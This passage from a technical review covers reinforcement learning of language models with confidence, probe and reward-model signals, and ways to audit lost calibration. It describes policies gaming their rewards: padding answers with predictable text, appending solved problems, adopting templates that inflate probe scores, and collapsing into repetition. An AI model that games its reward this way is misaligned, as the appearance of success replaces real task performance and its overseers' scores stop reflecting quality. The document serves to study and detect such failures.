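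|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

The self-certainty reward, which uses no labels, came close to the exact reward in mathematics and did better on code. But part of the gain probably comes from learning to follow instructions. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Before training, it had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so its low initial score is a poor measure of its arithmetic.

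Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, separated the two effects. They trained small Qwen models with self-certainty and two entropy rewards, then sorted Qwen2.5-3B's answers to MATH500 by correctness and format:

| Step | Right, proper format | Right, wrong format | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper gives the last total as 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261. The totals for right and wrong answers at step 40 appear to be swapped.) By step 20, the model gave 28 more answers that were both right and properly formatted, but it was solving no more problems than before. The gain was gone by step 40.

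In most of Zhang and colleagues' runs, accuracy peaked at about step 20 and then declined. They attribute the decline to overconfidence. As entropy falls, the model uses fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a second thought, and it settles on an answer too soon. They also mixed the weights of an untuned model and an instruction-tuned one in different proportions. Mixtures with an initial entropy of 0.489 or more improved under the self-certainty reward, while those at 0.436 or below barely did. This fits their view that confidence rewards help only models that are too uncertain. But mixtures with more of the instruction-tuned model also start with better formatting, so they have less to gain, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

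Zhao and colleagues used almost the same setup and describe their training as stable, though their figures are also consistent with a slight decline. Nearly all the improvement came in the first ten steps, after which the 3B model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500. Its final scores were slightly lower, but the differences are small enough to be noise.

### Later collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five confidence rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. Accuracy rose at first and later fell under nearly every setting they tried. With majority voting, the reward kept rising while accuracy on three mathematics competitions dropped. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

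The form of the reward determined how the text degenerated. Multiplying the probabilities of all tokens favours short answers, since every extra token lowers the product. Averaging over tokens removes that bias but rewards padding with predictable text, and the two entropy-based rewards led to repetition. Training with self-certainty or majority voting degraded most slowly. Zhao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained with an entropy reward, ended up repeating a single character whatever the prompt.

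Sharpening alone doesn't explain the collapse. If the model's most common answer to each problem never changed, accuracy on the training problems would level off at the accuracy of the first majority vote. But in some runs that started well, almost none of the rewarded answers were correct by the end. The most common answers must have changed, which breaks an assumption of the researchers' convergence theorem. The likely cause, described in the section on theory, is that an update for one problem also changes the answers to others.

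Results from training sets of different sizes support this. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, whereas runs with 512 or more collapsed. He and colleagues repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds; the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did. They explain that a model can memorise a few problems without changing its policy much elsewhere. The KL divergence from the original model was about twice as large with 512 problems as with 32.

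One experiment trained on 32 problems chosen because the original model's majority vote on them was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was correct and agreement was approaching 100%. If agreement is treated as the probability of being right, the calibration gap on these problems was close to its maximum of 1. Accuracy on two mathematics competitions still improved, perhaps because the model was learning format as well as wrong answers. Benchmark scores can therefore improve even when the reward is entirely wrong about the training problems, which is a reason to measure calibration directly instead of inferring it from those scores.

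### Predicting the outcome from initial confidence

He et al. also trained the model on one problem at a time, for 100 epochs each, with an entropy reward. In 22 of 25 cases, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong while its confidence grew. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. The outcome depended on how well confidence ranked the answers to that problem, specifically on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct.

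One proposed measure for comparing whole models is the "Model Collapse Step", the step at which the accuracy of the majority-vote rewards falls below 1%. Models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. A short run with confidence rewards could therefore test whether a model is worth training, and across seven models it used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training.

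In the low-compute version of the test, the seven models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195, so much of the correlation could come from the difference between a fragile group and a robust one. The researchers also claim that the test needs no correct answers, but they define reward accuracy as agreement with the true reward, which requires correct answers to compute. The collapse step is also only an indirect measure of the initial match between confidence and correctness, which a labelled sample from the untrained model would measure directly.

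Entropy seems to be a poor substitute for that measurement. Zhang and colleagues found that models with high initial entropy gained more, but He and colleagues found that such models collapsed sooner. Both can be true, since the first result concerns early gains and the second concerns how long training stays stable.

### Frozen and live confidence scores

Zhao and colleagues trained one policy on self-certainty computed by the frozen original model, and another on self-certainty computed by the current policy itself. With the frozen scorer, the policy learned at around step 100 to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. This extra text was easy for the original model to predict, so average self-certainty rose, but accuracy collapsed. This failure did not appear when the policy scored its own text.

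This is a weak argument against frozen readings, because the policy found texts that the scorer overrates, which freezing was never expected to prevent. The live scorer did not reliably prevent padding either. A 7-billion-parameter model tended to go on to an unrelated problem after its answer, and the researchers' first attempt at training it with the live score made this worse. They had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more answers. The collapses that He and colleagues observed also occurred with live rewards.

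Padding can also inflate a probe's score. Suppose a mean-pooled linear probe gives the 20 tokens of a bad correction an average logit of −1, which is a score of 0.27. If the policy appends 60 tokens with an average logit of +2, the average becomes 1.25 and the score rises to 0.78, even though the bad correction is still there. An attention probe doesn't have to weight all tokens equally, but it can put too much weight on the added text.

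Two more of Zhao and colleagues' results match what happened to probes. Using self-certainty directly as a loss, so that the gradient flowed through it, produced a brief improvement and then collapse. The policy gradient, which uses the score only to compare answers, was stable under the same conditions. Confidence also rose in the model trained only on correct answers, so confidence measured on the current model drifts even when it isn't rewarded, as the old probe's scores did in the logic puzzles.

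Self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones best in the model trained on it, even though training raised self-certainty for both. A mapping from self-certainty to probability fitted before training would therefore have needed refitting afterwards.

### Rewarding calibration itself

Confidence rewards fail because more confidence always pays. One can instead reward confidence for being accurate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer and then state a probability $q$ that the answer is correct. With $Y = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

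$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score with a minus sign. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big]$$
$$\phantom{\mathbb{E}[R]} = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any answer, the best choice is therefore $q = p$, the true probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. If the reward were just $q$, the best choice would be $q = 1$ for every answer.

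Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could earn the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score brings this problem back even when correctness is rewarded, because a certainly wrong answer with $q = 0$ earns 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns $0.5 - \log 2 \approx -0.19$ on average. The Brier version has a milder drawback on hard questions, where raising the chance of success from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 under a reward for correctness alone.

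Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model could not always determine the answer. The last column gives the expected calibration error on six other question sets.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
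| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Same model with a linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The second row exactly matches the results of a model that always states 100% confidence and is right 63% of the time. Adding the Brier term removed most of this overconfidence and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. In mathematics, the expected calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy almost unchanged at 72.7%.

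The reward affected calibration more than the instruction to think about uncertainty did. The model trained only on correctness still had a calibration error of 0.34 when given that instruction. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without it.

The results don't support the paper's broader claim that ordinary reinforcement learning damages calibration. On HotpotQA, the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose while confidence was already very high. Calibration got worse only on the other tasks. The model trained with the Brier term also doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones very well. If it had always stated 62% confidence, its Brier score would have been 0.235, not much worse than the 0.21 it achieved.

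The linear probe's Brier score was no better than that of a constant guess, and its calibration barely carried over to other tasks. The probe used only the last layer, which may not be the best one, so these results are weak evidence about probes in general.

A Brier reward needs the true outcome of every training answer, and feature rewards exist because such outcomes are hard to obtain. Replacing the outcome with a probe's score $s$ would not help. The reward becomes $s - (q-s)^2$, where $q$ is the policy's stated confidence. For any given text, this is highest at $q = s$, where it equals $s$. The policy would learn to state the probe's score as its own confidence and would still gain from raising that score by any means. The Brier term can correct overconfidence only if the outcome comes from a source other than the probe.

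### Learned reward models

Reward models trained on human preferences are the older and more widely used case. Liu and colleagues describe the usual construction. One takes a pretrained language model, removes its output layer and adds a linear layer that turns the final activations into a single number $r$. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and training fits

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

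In form, the last layer is a linear probe. But training usually adjusts the whole network beneath it as well.

Only differences between rewards have meaning, so a reward model's calibration is measured on comparisons. If the model is calibrated, annotators choose A in 80% of the pairs where it predicts an 80% chance that they prefer A. Suppose all the original policy's answers have a reward of 1 and all the trained policy's answers have a reward of 3. The model then predicts that the new answers will win $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, of comparisons. If annotators prefer them only 60% of the time, the prediction is 28 percentage points too high, which is the counterpart of a probe's calibration gap.

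Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how true reward changes under optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for human judgements throughout, they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human annotators. It labelled comparisons, smaller proxy models learned from those labels, and the policy was optimised against a proxy. With distance measured as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$, the gold reward relative to its starting value followed the curves

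$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Each method has its own fitted constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and this $\beta$ is not the KL weight. The square root is a natural choice because, for weak optimisation, the KL optimum raises the mean score by about $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ times the score's standard deviation.

The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, best-of-$n$ selection peaks at a KL divergence of about 2.8, or the best of 43 answers. Beyond that point, more selection makes the answers worse even though their proxy reward keeps increasing. Such a peak is a sign of miscalibration, by the argument in the section on theory. Its location can't be predicted for a new reward, because the constants have to be fitted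 to measurements of the true reward.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, argues that reward models compress many aspects of quality into one number, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a convincing fabrication, can receive the same reward. Optimisation then favours whichever is easier to produce. This is another description of how calibration fails when training changes the mix of outputs at a given score. The hypothesis is too general to predict how much calibration a particular training run will lose.

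A judge that loses accuracy during training can regain it. He and colleagues trained small Qwen models on Countdown, the arithmetic game in which a probe reward had led to collapse, and used the model's own verdict on each finished answer as the reward. The verdicts became less accurate at around step 200, as the policy began to exploit them. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, and the share of correct answers rose throughout training. They count this as an external reward because checking an equation is easier than finding one, although the verdict comes from the model being trained. The verdict also comes after the answer, unlike the Countdown probe's score, so a wrong equation can lower the reward.

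### What carries over to probes

The curves for reward models are the closest guide to a probe with a frozen reading. Live confidence rewards are a better guide to a probe with a current reading, but their collapse times don't apply directly because they use no labels, while a probe has at least learned to separate good examples from bad ones.

Probes and reward models also differ in their number of fitted parameters. A linear probe on a model with 4,096 activations per token, such as LLaMA 7B, has 4,097 parameters, while a reward model built from the same network has about seven billion. A small probe has less room to overfit, but it also can't change the features it uses. If the original model represents a confident style and a correct answer in similar ways, the probe may be unable to separate them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger reward models withstood optimisation better,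 so we shouldn't assume that a smaller scorer is safer. Their finding may not apply to probes, though, because a small probe can use the activations of a very large network.

Probes also have the advantage of predicting something that can be checked. If annotators prefer one answer over another by 60 to 40, there may be no further fact about which is better, and a different group of annotators may reverse the result. But whether a date in a correction is wrong doesn't depend on who is asked. If a probe gives 0.6 to each of a thousand such claims, a reliable check can confirm or refute that rate, including for claims the policy wrote late in training.

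## Measurements that reveal lost calibration during a run

To find out whether a probe is still calibrated, researchers have to label some of the policy's current outputs and compare the labels with the probe's scores. A few hundred labels at a time are enough to detect large errors. Once researchers have found an error this way, other measurements help explain it.

| Measurement | What it detects | Cost | What it misses |
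|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh audit of current outputs | Scores that no longer match outcomes | 100 to 400 labels per check | Mistakes that the labeller shares with the probe; rare kinds of output |
| Sequential test | Loss of calibration, with a fixed false-alarm rate however often one checks | Nothing beyond the audit labels | The size and kind of error |
| Old and new text under frozen and current readings | Whether new text or shifted activations caused the error | Extra passes through two models | Why the text or the activations changed |
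| Refitted probe against the old one | Information that the old weights no longer pick up | Several hundred labels for fitting | Wrong labels; information that neither probe can use |
| Surface traits against score and truth | Styles that score well without being right | Almost nothing beyond the audit labels | Traits that nobody thought to count |
| Reward, KL distance, share of scores near 1 | Sudden changes in the run | Nothing | Whether the outputs are good |

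### Why labels are necessary

In the template example from the section on theory, selecting the best answers and adding the closing line to all answers both produce a score of 0.8 for every answer. However, 80% of the answers are correct in the first case and only 50% in the second. The rewards and scores are the same, so only labels can distinguish the two outcomes.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls a measurement failure structural if no function of the available signals could reveal it, and incidental if a known check would reveal it but nobody has installed it. One example is a bug in TRL, a widely used training library. The code replaced per-token corrections with an average over the sequence, yet the loss kept falling as usual. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with another team's specification. By these definitions, lost calibration is a structural failure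 for someone who has only the probe's scores, and an incidental one for someone who could obtain labels but doesn't.

KL divergence can't replace labels either. In the two Countdown runs of Yeung and Ramaswamy, the KL divergence was similar at step 40 of run A (0.23) and step 30 of run B (0.20), but the calibration gaps at those steps were 0.16 and 0.72. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, even though the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01.

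*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends measuring KL divergence on neutral prompts every 25 to 50 steps to check whether the model's general behaviour has drifted. This is sensible, but a policy can keep its general behaviour and still learn a template for the rewarded task.

A pile-up of scores near 1 is also ambiguous, because a policy that has mastered the task would produce it too. But it does show that the probe no longer distinguishes between outputs. Wolf and colleagues checked reward variance before training, and this is a reason to repeat that check during training.

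### The fresh audit

In an audit, researchers take the policy's latest outputs, record each one's score, and obtain the ground truth for some of them. They should record the score before any clipping or multiplication.

When an exact check is available, researchers can label every training answer. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems, using a separate judge model of about 26 billion parameters to supply the reward. A trained output layer turns the judge's last activations into a probability that the answer is correct, so the judge works much like a probe on a frozen model. The researchers also graded every training answer against the answer key, but these grades did not affect the reward. Over 25,600 answers in 100 steps, the judge's mean score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, and its AUROC was 0.956. Accuracy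 on the held-out MATH500 test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as with the answer key as the reward (76.9%).

They repeated the training for 50 steps on problems that the original model mostly failed. The judge still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but its mean score was 0.28 when only 17% of answers were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this gap of +0.11 to the judge's final rescaling, which they had fitted to answers of mixed difficulty. If so, the gap existed before the first update, and training did not cause it. A figure for step 0 would settle the question, but the paper gives only averages over the run. (It is also a company's evaluation of its own model, with one run per reward.)

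Without an exact check, labels cost money, so researchers have to sample. A purely random sample may contain few outputs from some parts of the score range, which makes the slope hard to estimate. Sampling a fixed number from each score bin solves this, but the labelled outputs are then no longer representative. The remedy is to weight each bin by its share $W_m$ of all current outputs:

$$\hat g = \sum_m W_m\,(\bar s_m - \bar y_m), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat g)^2 = \sum_m W_m^2\,\frac{v_m}{n_m}.$$

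Here $\hat g$ is the estimated calibration gap, $n_m$ is the number of labels in bin $m$, and $v_m$ is the variance of score minus outcome within the bin. Each labelled output therefore has weight $W_m/n_m$. In the following invented example, a policy is well into training and researchers label 40 outputs per bin:

| Mean score | Share of outputs | Labels | Good | Weight per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
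| 0.1 | 5% | 40 | 6 | 0.00125 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 40 | 12 | 0.00125 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 40 | 18 | 0.0025 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 40 | 24 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 40 | 24 | 0.015 |

Weighting raises the estimated mean score from 0.50 to 0.75, the frequency of good outputs from 0.42 to 0.55, and the gap between them from 0.08 to 0.20. The unweighted gap is too low because most current outputs are in the top bin, where the error is largest. A logistic regression with the same weights gives a calibration slope of about 0.36, far below the ideal of 1.

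Labelling equal numbers of outputs per bin is an inefficient way to estimate the gap. In this example it gives a standard error of 0.050, while a random sample of 200 outputs would give 0.035. A compromise is to label 20 outputs in each of the lowest three bins, 40 in the next and 100 in the top bin. This gives 0.036 and still covers the whole range. The top-bin error of 0.30 then has a standard error of 0.05, compared with 0.08 with equal numbers per bin.

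To measure AUROC within prompts, researchers have to label several outputs for the same prompt, and only prompts with both good and bad outputs are informative. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main run, 57% of the groups of eight outputs were entirely right or entirely wrong. At that rate, labelling 25 groups would take 200 labels, and only about 11 of the groups would be informative.

Labels from complete groups are also poor for estimating the gap, because outputs for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If their correctness has a correlation of 0.5, 200 labels from 25 groups give about as much information as 44 independent labels. An audit should therefore use separate samples for the two purposes, one with many prompts and one with complete groups.

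### How many labels are enough

For a random sample of $n$ outputs, a cautious estimate of the gap's standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of good outputs. This formula is exact if researchers compare the frequency in the sample with the mean score of all current outputs, which they know from the training log. Near $p = 0.5$ it gives 0.050 for 100 labels, 0.035 for 200 and 0.025 for 400.

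Averaging score minus outcome over the labelled outputs is usually more precise, because a good probe predicts part of the variation in outcomes. For a calibrated probe, the variance of score minus outcome equals the Brier score. With a Brier score of 0.077, as in Agnihotri and Kapoor's main run, the standard errors would be about 0.028, 0.020 and 0.014 for 100, 200 and 400 labels. The less precise method would then need about three times as many labels to match them.

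The Countdown runs show when such audits would raise an alarm. Yeung and Ramaswamy published values for six steps: 0, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 99. Suppose researchers audit at each of them and want at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in the whole run. Dividing the 5% among six checks gives a threshold of 2.64 standard errors. The cautious formula applies, since the report gives no Brier score. For the change since step 0, the standard error is about 1.4 times as large because both audits contribute. The table shows the first published step at which the logged value exceeds the threshold:

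| Labels per audit | Run A: gap | Run A: change since step 0 | Run B: gap | Run B: change since step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| 200 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| 400 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

In run A, an alarm on the gap itself is hard to interpret. With 200 or 400 labels, it would go off at step 0 because the scores are too low. It would not go off at steps 20 and 30, as the scores rise through the correct level, but would go off again at step 40 because they are too high. The change in the gap since step 0 is a better alarm for decalibration because it keeps growing, from 0.10 at step 20 to 0.15 at step 30 and 0.28 at step 40. The gap itself shows whether the scores can be used as probabilities.

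Even 100 labels would have prevented most of the damage. At step 40, run A's logged accuracy was still 0.53, compared with 0.57 at the start and 0.32 at the end. In run B, any label budget would have revealed a problem before the first update.

The steps in the table are approximate. A real audit's results would vary around the logged values, so 400 labels would detect the change at step 20 only about 58% of the time, while 100 labels would detect it at step 40 about 91% of the time. The logged values may also be noisy. If each is the average of one batch of 128 answers, its standard error is about 0.04. This noise might explain part of run A's initial gap of −0.12, since Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that the probe's mean score matched accuracy on their evaluation data to within 0.4 percentage points. The logged accuracy may also include partial credit for well-formed wrong answers. Removing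 that credit would not alter the steps at which the change since step 0 is detected, but detecting run A's initial gap would then take 400 labels.

The cost of an audit depends on the labeller. An audit of 400 labels would cost about 26 cents at the price per label in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, or about $14 using a judge with web search at one request per label. Ten audits with web search would add $140 to the roughly $3,800 cost of a run like the one on Gemma. Human experts cost far more, but a small sample of their labels can reveal mistakes that the judge and the probe share.

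### Sequential tests

Dividing the 5% among six checks works only if researchers fix the number of checks in advance. If they run an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate 20 times, each time on fresh labels, a perfectly calibrated probe has a 64% chance of failing at least once. Weather forecasters have the same problem because they check their forecasts continuously. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) presents tests that remain valid no matter when one looks at the results or stops testing.

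These tests use e-values. An e-value is a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the probe is calibrated, so a large value is evidence of miscalibration. One simple version for probes multiplies one factor per label:

$$M_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_i\,(y_i - s_i)\big).$$

Here $s_i$ is the score and $y_i$ the outcome. Researchers choose $\lambda_i$ before they know the outcome, as if placing a bet, and keep it small enough that no factor can be negative. A negative $\lambda_i$ is a bet that the score is too high. If the probe is calibrated, the average outcome at score $s_i$ is $s_i$, so every factor has an expected value of 1 whatever the bet. By Ville's inequality, the chance of $M_n$ ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. An alarm that goes off when $M_n$ reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole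 run.

Suppose all the labelled outputs have a score of 0.9 and $\lambda_i = -1$. Each good output then multiplies $M_n$ by 0.9 and each bad one multiplies it by 1.9. If 90% are good, the expected factor is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 1. $M_n$ reaches 20 after about 15 labels if only 60% are good, and after nearly 70 if 80% are good.

Calibration is defined separately for each score, so this test needs no weights when researchers choose outputs by score. They can label mostly high-scoring outputs, which training pushes the policy to produce. But the test also detects small errors and errors that existed before training. To tolerate scores that are up to 0.1 too high, researchers can replace $s_i$ with $s_i - 0.1$ and bet only in the negative direction. To test for a change since the start, they can first correct the scores using labels from step 0.

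Late outcomes complicate the method in forecasting. When forecasters predict several months ahead every month, their forecasts overlap, and simply multiplying the e-values is no longer valid. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) describes two remedies, changing the stopping rule or shrinking each e-value by a correction factor. Late audit labels should cause less trouble if each one concerns a separate text and researchers process the texts in the order they sampled them. Processing labels as they arrive could bias the test if false claims take longer to check than true ones.

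An alarm does not show which kind of error caused it. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) makes this point about e-values for weather forecasts, and suggests plotting them over time to find periods to study more closely. After an alarm in a training run, the gap, slope and top-bin error can help describe the error.

### Correlation between proxy and true reward

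Sahoo and Shenk propose tracking the correlation between the training reward and the true reward over a moving window, which they set to 128. Their true reward is +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, and they gave it no weight in training. They expected a correlation near 1 in a healthy run and near or below 0 once the policy exploits the training reward.

Over the whole run, accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%, almost entirely because the share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90% to 11%. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, but the reward favoured longer responses, which grew until they reached the 256-token limit before giving it. The correlation stayed near zero throughout training and ended at −0.02. This correctly indicates a bad reward, but it can't show when the damage occurred, because the correlation was near zero from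 the start.

The more serious problem for a probe is that correlation does not change when every score shifts by the same amount, so it would not reveal a rise of 0.2 in every score. The correlation can also fall to zero while the probe remains calibrated, for example when the policy's outputs become so similar that they all score 0.8 and 80% of them are good.

Sahoo and Shenk's second measure, the Regret Gap, does respond to an offset. It subtracts the rise in true reward from the rise in proxy reward:

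$$\mathrm{RG}_t = \big[\bar r_p(t) - \bar r_p(0)\big] - \alpha\,\big[\bar r_{\mathrm{true}}(t) - \bar r_{\mathrm{true}}(0)\big].$$

The constant $\alpha$ converts between the two scales. They estimate it from the first 10% of training, assuming that both rewards still move together. That assumption was probably wrong in their run, because held-out accuracy fell from 50% to 33% during that period. A probe's score doesn't need the conversion when outcomes are 0 and 1, so $\alpha$ is 1 and the Regret Gap becomes the change in the calibration gap since step 0.

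### Locating the cause

When an audit finds an error, researchers can locate it by comparing four gaps. They need labelled outputs from step 0 and from the current policy, preferably for the same prompts, and they score both sets with the original and the current model's activations. Here is an invented result:

| | Frozen reading | Current reading |
|---|---|---|
| Text from step 0 | +0.02 | +0.10 |
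| Current text | +0.15 | +0.27 |

The gap has grown by 0.25, from 0.02 to 0.27. New text accounts for 0.13 of this, since the gap rises to 0.15 even with the original activations. Shifted activations account for the other 0.12. The same shift adds only 0.08 on the old text, so the activations have changed more on the kind of text that the policy now writes.

The comparison needs only the labels from the two audits. Measuring the difference between the two readings requires no labels, because both apply to the same outputs and the true outcome cancels, so researchers can measure it precisely on thousands of texts. This difference is the representation drift that Wong and colleagues measured. A reward based on a frozen reading depends only on the first column, but the second matters if the same probe will also monitor the finished model.

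One can also check which of the model's features training has changed. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from the original model and all later checkpoints, so that each feature meant the same thing at every step. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on mathematics, the changes were small and mostly concerned formatting, such as paragraph breaks and formula delimiters. The changes were larger in late layers, and about 86% of the total increase in amplified features occurred in the first 50 steps. These results are a reason to audit often at the start and to be careful with probes on late layers. But the method needs activations from every checkpoint, so it can explain a finished run but can't warn of problems during one.

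Comparing the old probe with a refitted one, as in the logic puzzles, shows whether the old weights are out of date. With a few hundred labels, an AUROC advantage of 0.02 or 0.03 for the refitted probe could easily be chance. When the comparison is meant to diagnose a reward, both probes should use the activations the reward is computed from. If the refitted probe does better on the original model's activations, the new text itself requires different weights.

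Surface traits such as length, headings, stock phrases and expressions of confidence can show what the policy has learned to write. Measuring a trait's correlation with the score requires no labels, and the audit's labels are enough to measure its correlation with truth. If a trait stays correlated with the score but stops being correlated with truth, it is a likely source of the gap. With 200 labels in each audit, the standard error of a change in correlation is about 0.1, so the drop from 0.32 to 0.03 for the style markers in Countdown would be detectable.

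Correlation alone can fail here too, because a trait that every output shares correlates with nothing. Researchers should also track how common each trait is and compute the calibration gap among the outputs with that trait.

### Rescaling and refitting

The easiest response to an alarm is to rescale the scores, for example by Platt scaling on labels from current outputs. The mean score then matches the share of good outputs again, and thresholds can again be read as probabilities, but the ranking of outputs does not change. If every answer has the template and scores 0.8, rescaling can lower them all to the correct value of 0.5, but the policy still has nothing to learn from because the scores are all the same.

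The labels have to come from the same kind of data that is being scored. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their judge's rescaling to mathematics answers, and its expected calibration error on programming problems was 0.142. Refitting the two parameters with 100 programming labels reduced this to 0.090, some of which is probably sampling noise. They also rescaled the next-token probabilities of the language model their judge is based on. The parameters fitted to mathematics made calibration worse in all four other fields, and the error on instruction-following rose from 0.199 to 0.300.

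Rescaling may also have little effect on what the policy learns. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) tested eight linear corrections to the reward during training, and the results hardly differed.

Refitting can also repair the ranking, but how much depends on the texts. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models to be less harmful with a loss that differentiates through a probe on the current activations. When they held the probe's weights fixed, its scores improved but the model kept complying with harmful requests. When they updated the probe after every step, the model became much less harmful, and a new probe could still detect harmfulness afterwards.

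The probe was updated with the original 1,500 labelled responses, passed through the current model. This needs no new labels and corrects for shifted activations, but the probe learns nothing about new kinds of text. The trained models often reinterpreted harmful requests as benign ones, for example by answering a question about bombs with a harmless recipe. The original labels can't show whether the probe scores such answers correctly.

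To correct errors on new text, researchers need labels on current outputs. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) refitted a linear probe at every step, using recent outputs that an automatic checker had graded. The probe's prediction of the average reward for a prompt serves as the baseline in the advantage, while the checker supplies the reward. Every 40 steps, they compared the probe's predictions with the results of eight new answers per validation prompt. Both the mean absolute error and the correlation stayed stable as the policy improved. The absolute error would have revealed an offset that the correlation misses.

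*ActProbe* (2026) does something similar in robotics, where a simulator supplies the outcomes. It retrains a failure detector from scratch at every step and resets the detector's threshold using the scores of current successes. Both methods need many labels, which are usually scarce in tasks that need feature rewards.

Refitting is not always worthwhile. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour and periodically regenerated the labels from its current responses. Regenerating the labels added 25% to 60% to the training time without improving the results, because the responses had changed too little after about 250 steps. An audit can show whether new labels are likely to help.

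Refitting a reward probe many times also risks the outcome Nanda described, in which no such probe can read the model any longer. If the probe reads activations from a frozen copy of the model, the policy earns no reward for changing its own activations, but it can still learn to produce texts that each new version of the probe overrates.

### Referral and stopping

Another response is to send outputs with uncertain probe scores to a more expensive judge and replace those scores with its verdicts. This corrects errors among the uncertain outputs but misses confident errors, which training tends to produce. At the end of both Countdown runs, when the mean score was 0.99, a rule that referred only outputs scored between 0.2 and 0.8 would have sent almost nothing to the exact checker. A referral rule should therefore also include a random share of high-scoring outputs.

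Referral can quickly use up the savings from a probe. At the price Prasad and colleagues estimate for Gemini with web search, referring one output in twenty over 300 steps would cost about $17,200, more than four times as much as their probe run.

If the ranking within prompts has collapsed, or the gap keeps growing after a repair, the remaining option is to stop the run and return to a checkpoint from before the alarm. This limits the damage but does not repair the probe, so training with the same reward would probably lead to the same result. The labelled outputs from the failed run are useful for fitting the next probe because they contain the texts that the old one overrated.

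### Keeping the audit separate

A probe should not be audited on labels already used to fit it, because it will match those labels better than new ones and so look better than it is. Researchers should audit the probe first, then use the labels to refit it and draw a new sample for the next audit. Choi and colleagues also follow this order, scoring new outputs at every step before using them to update the probe.

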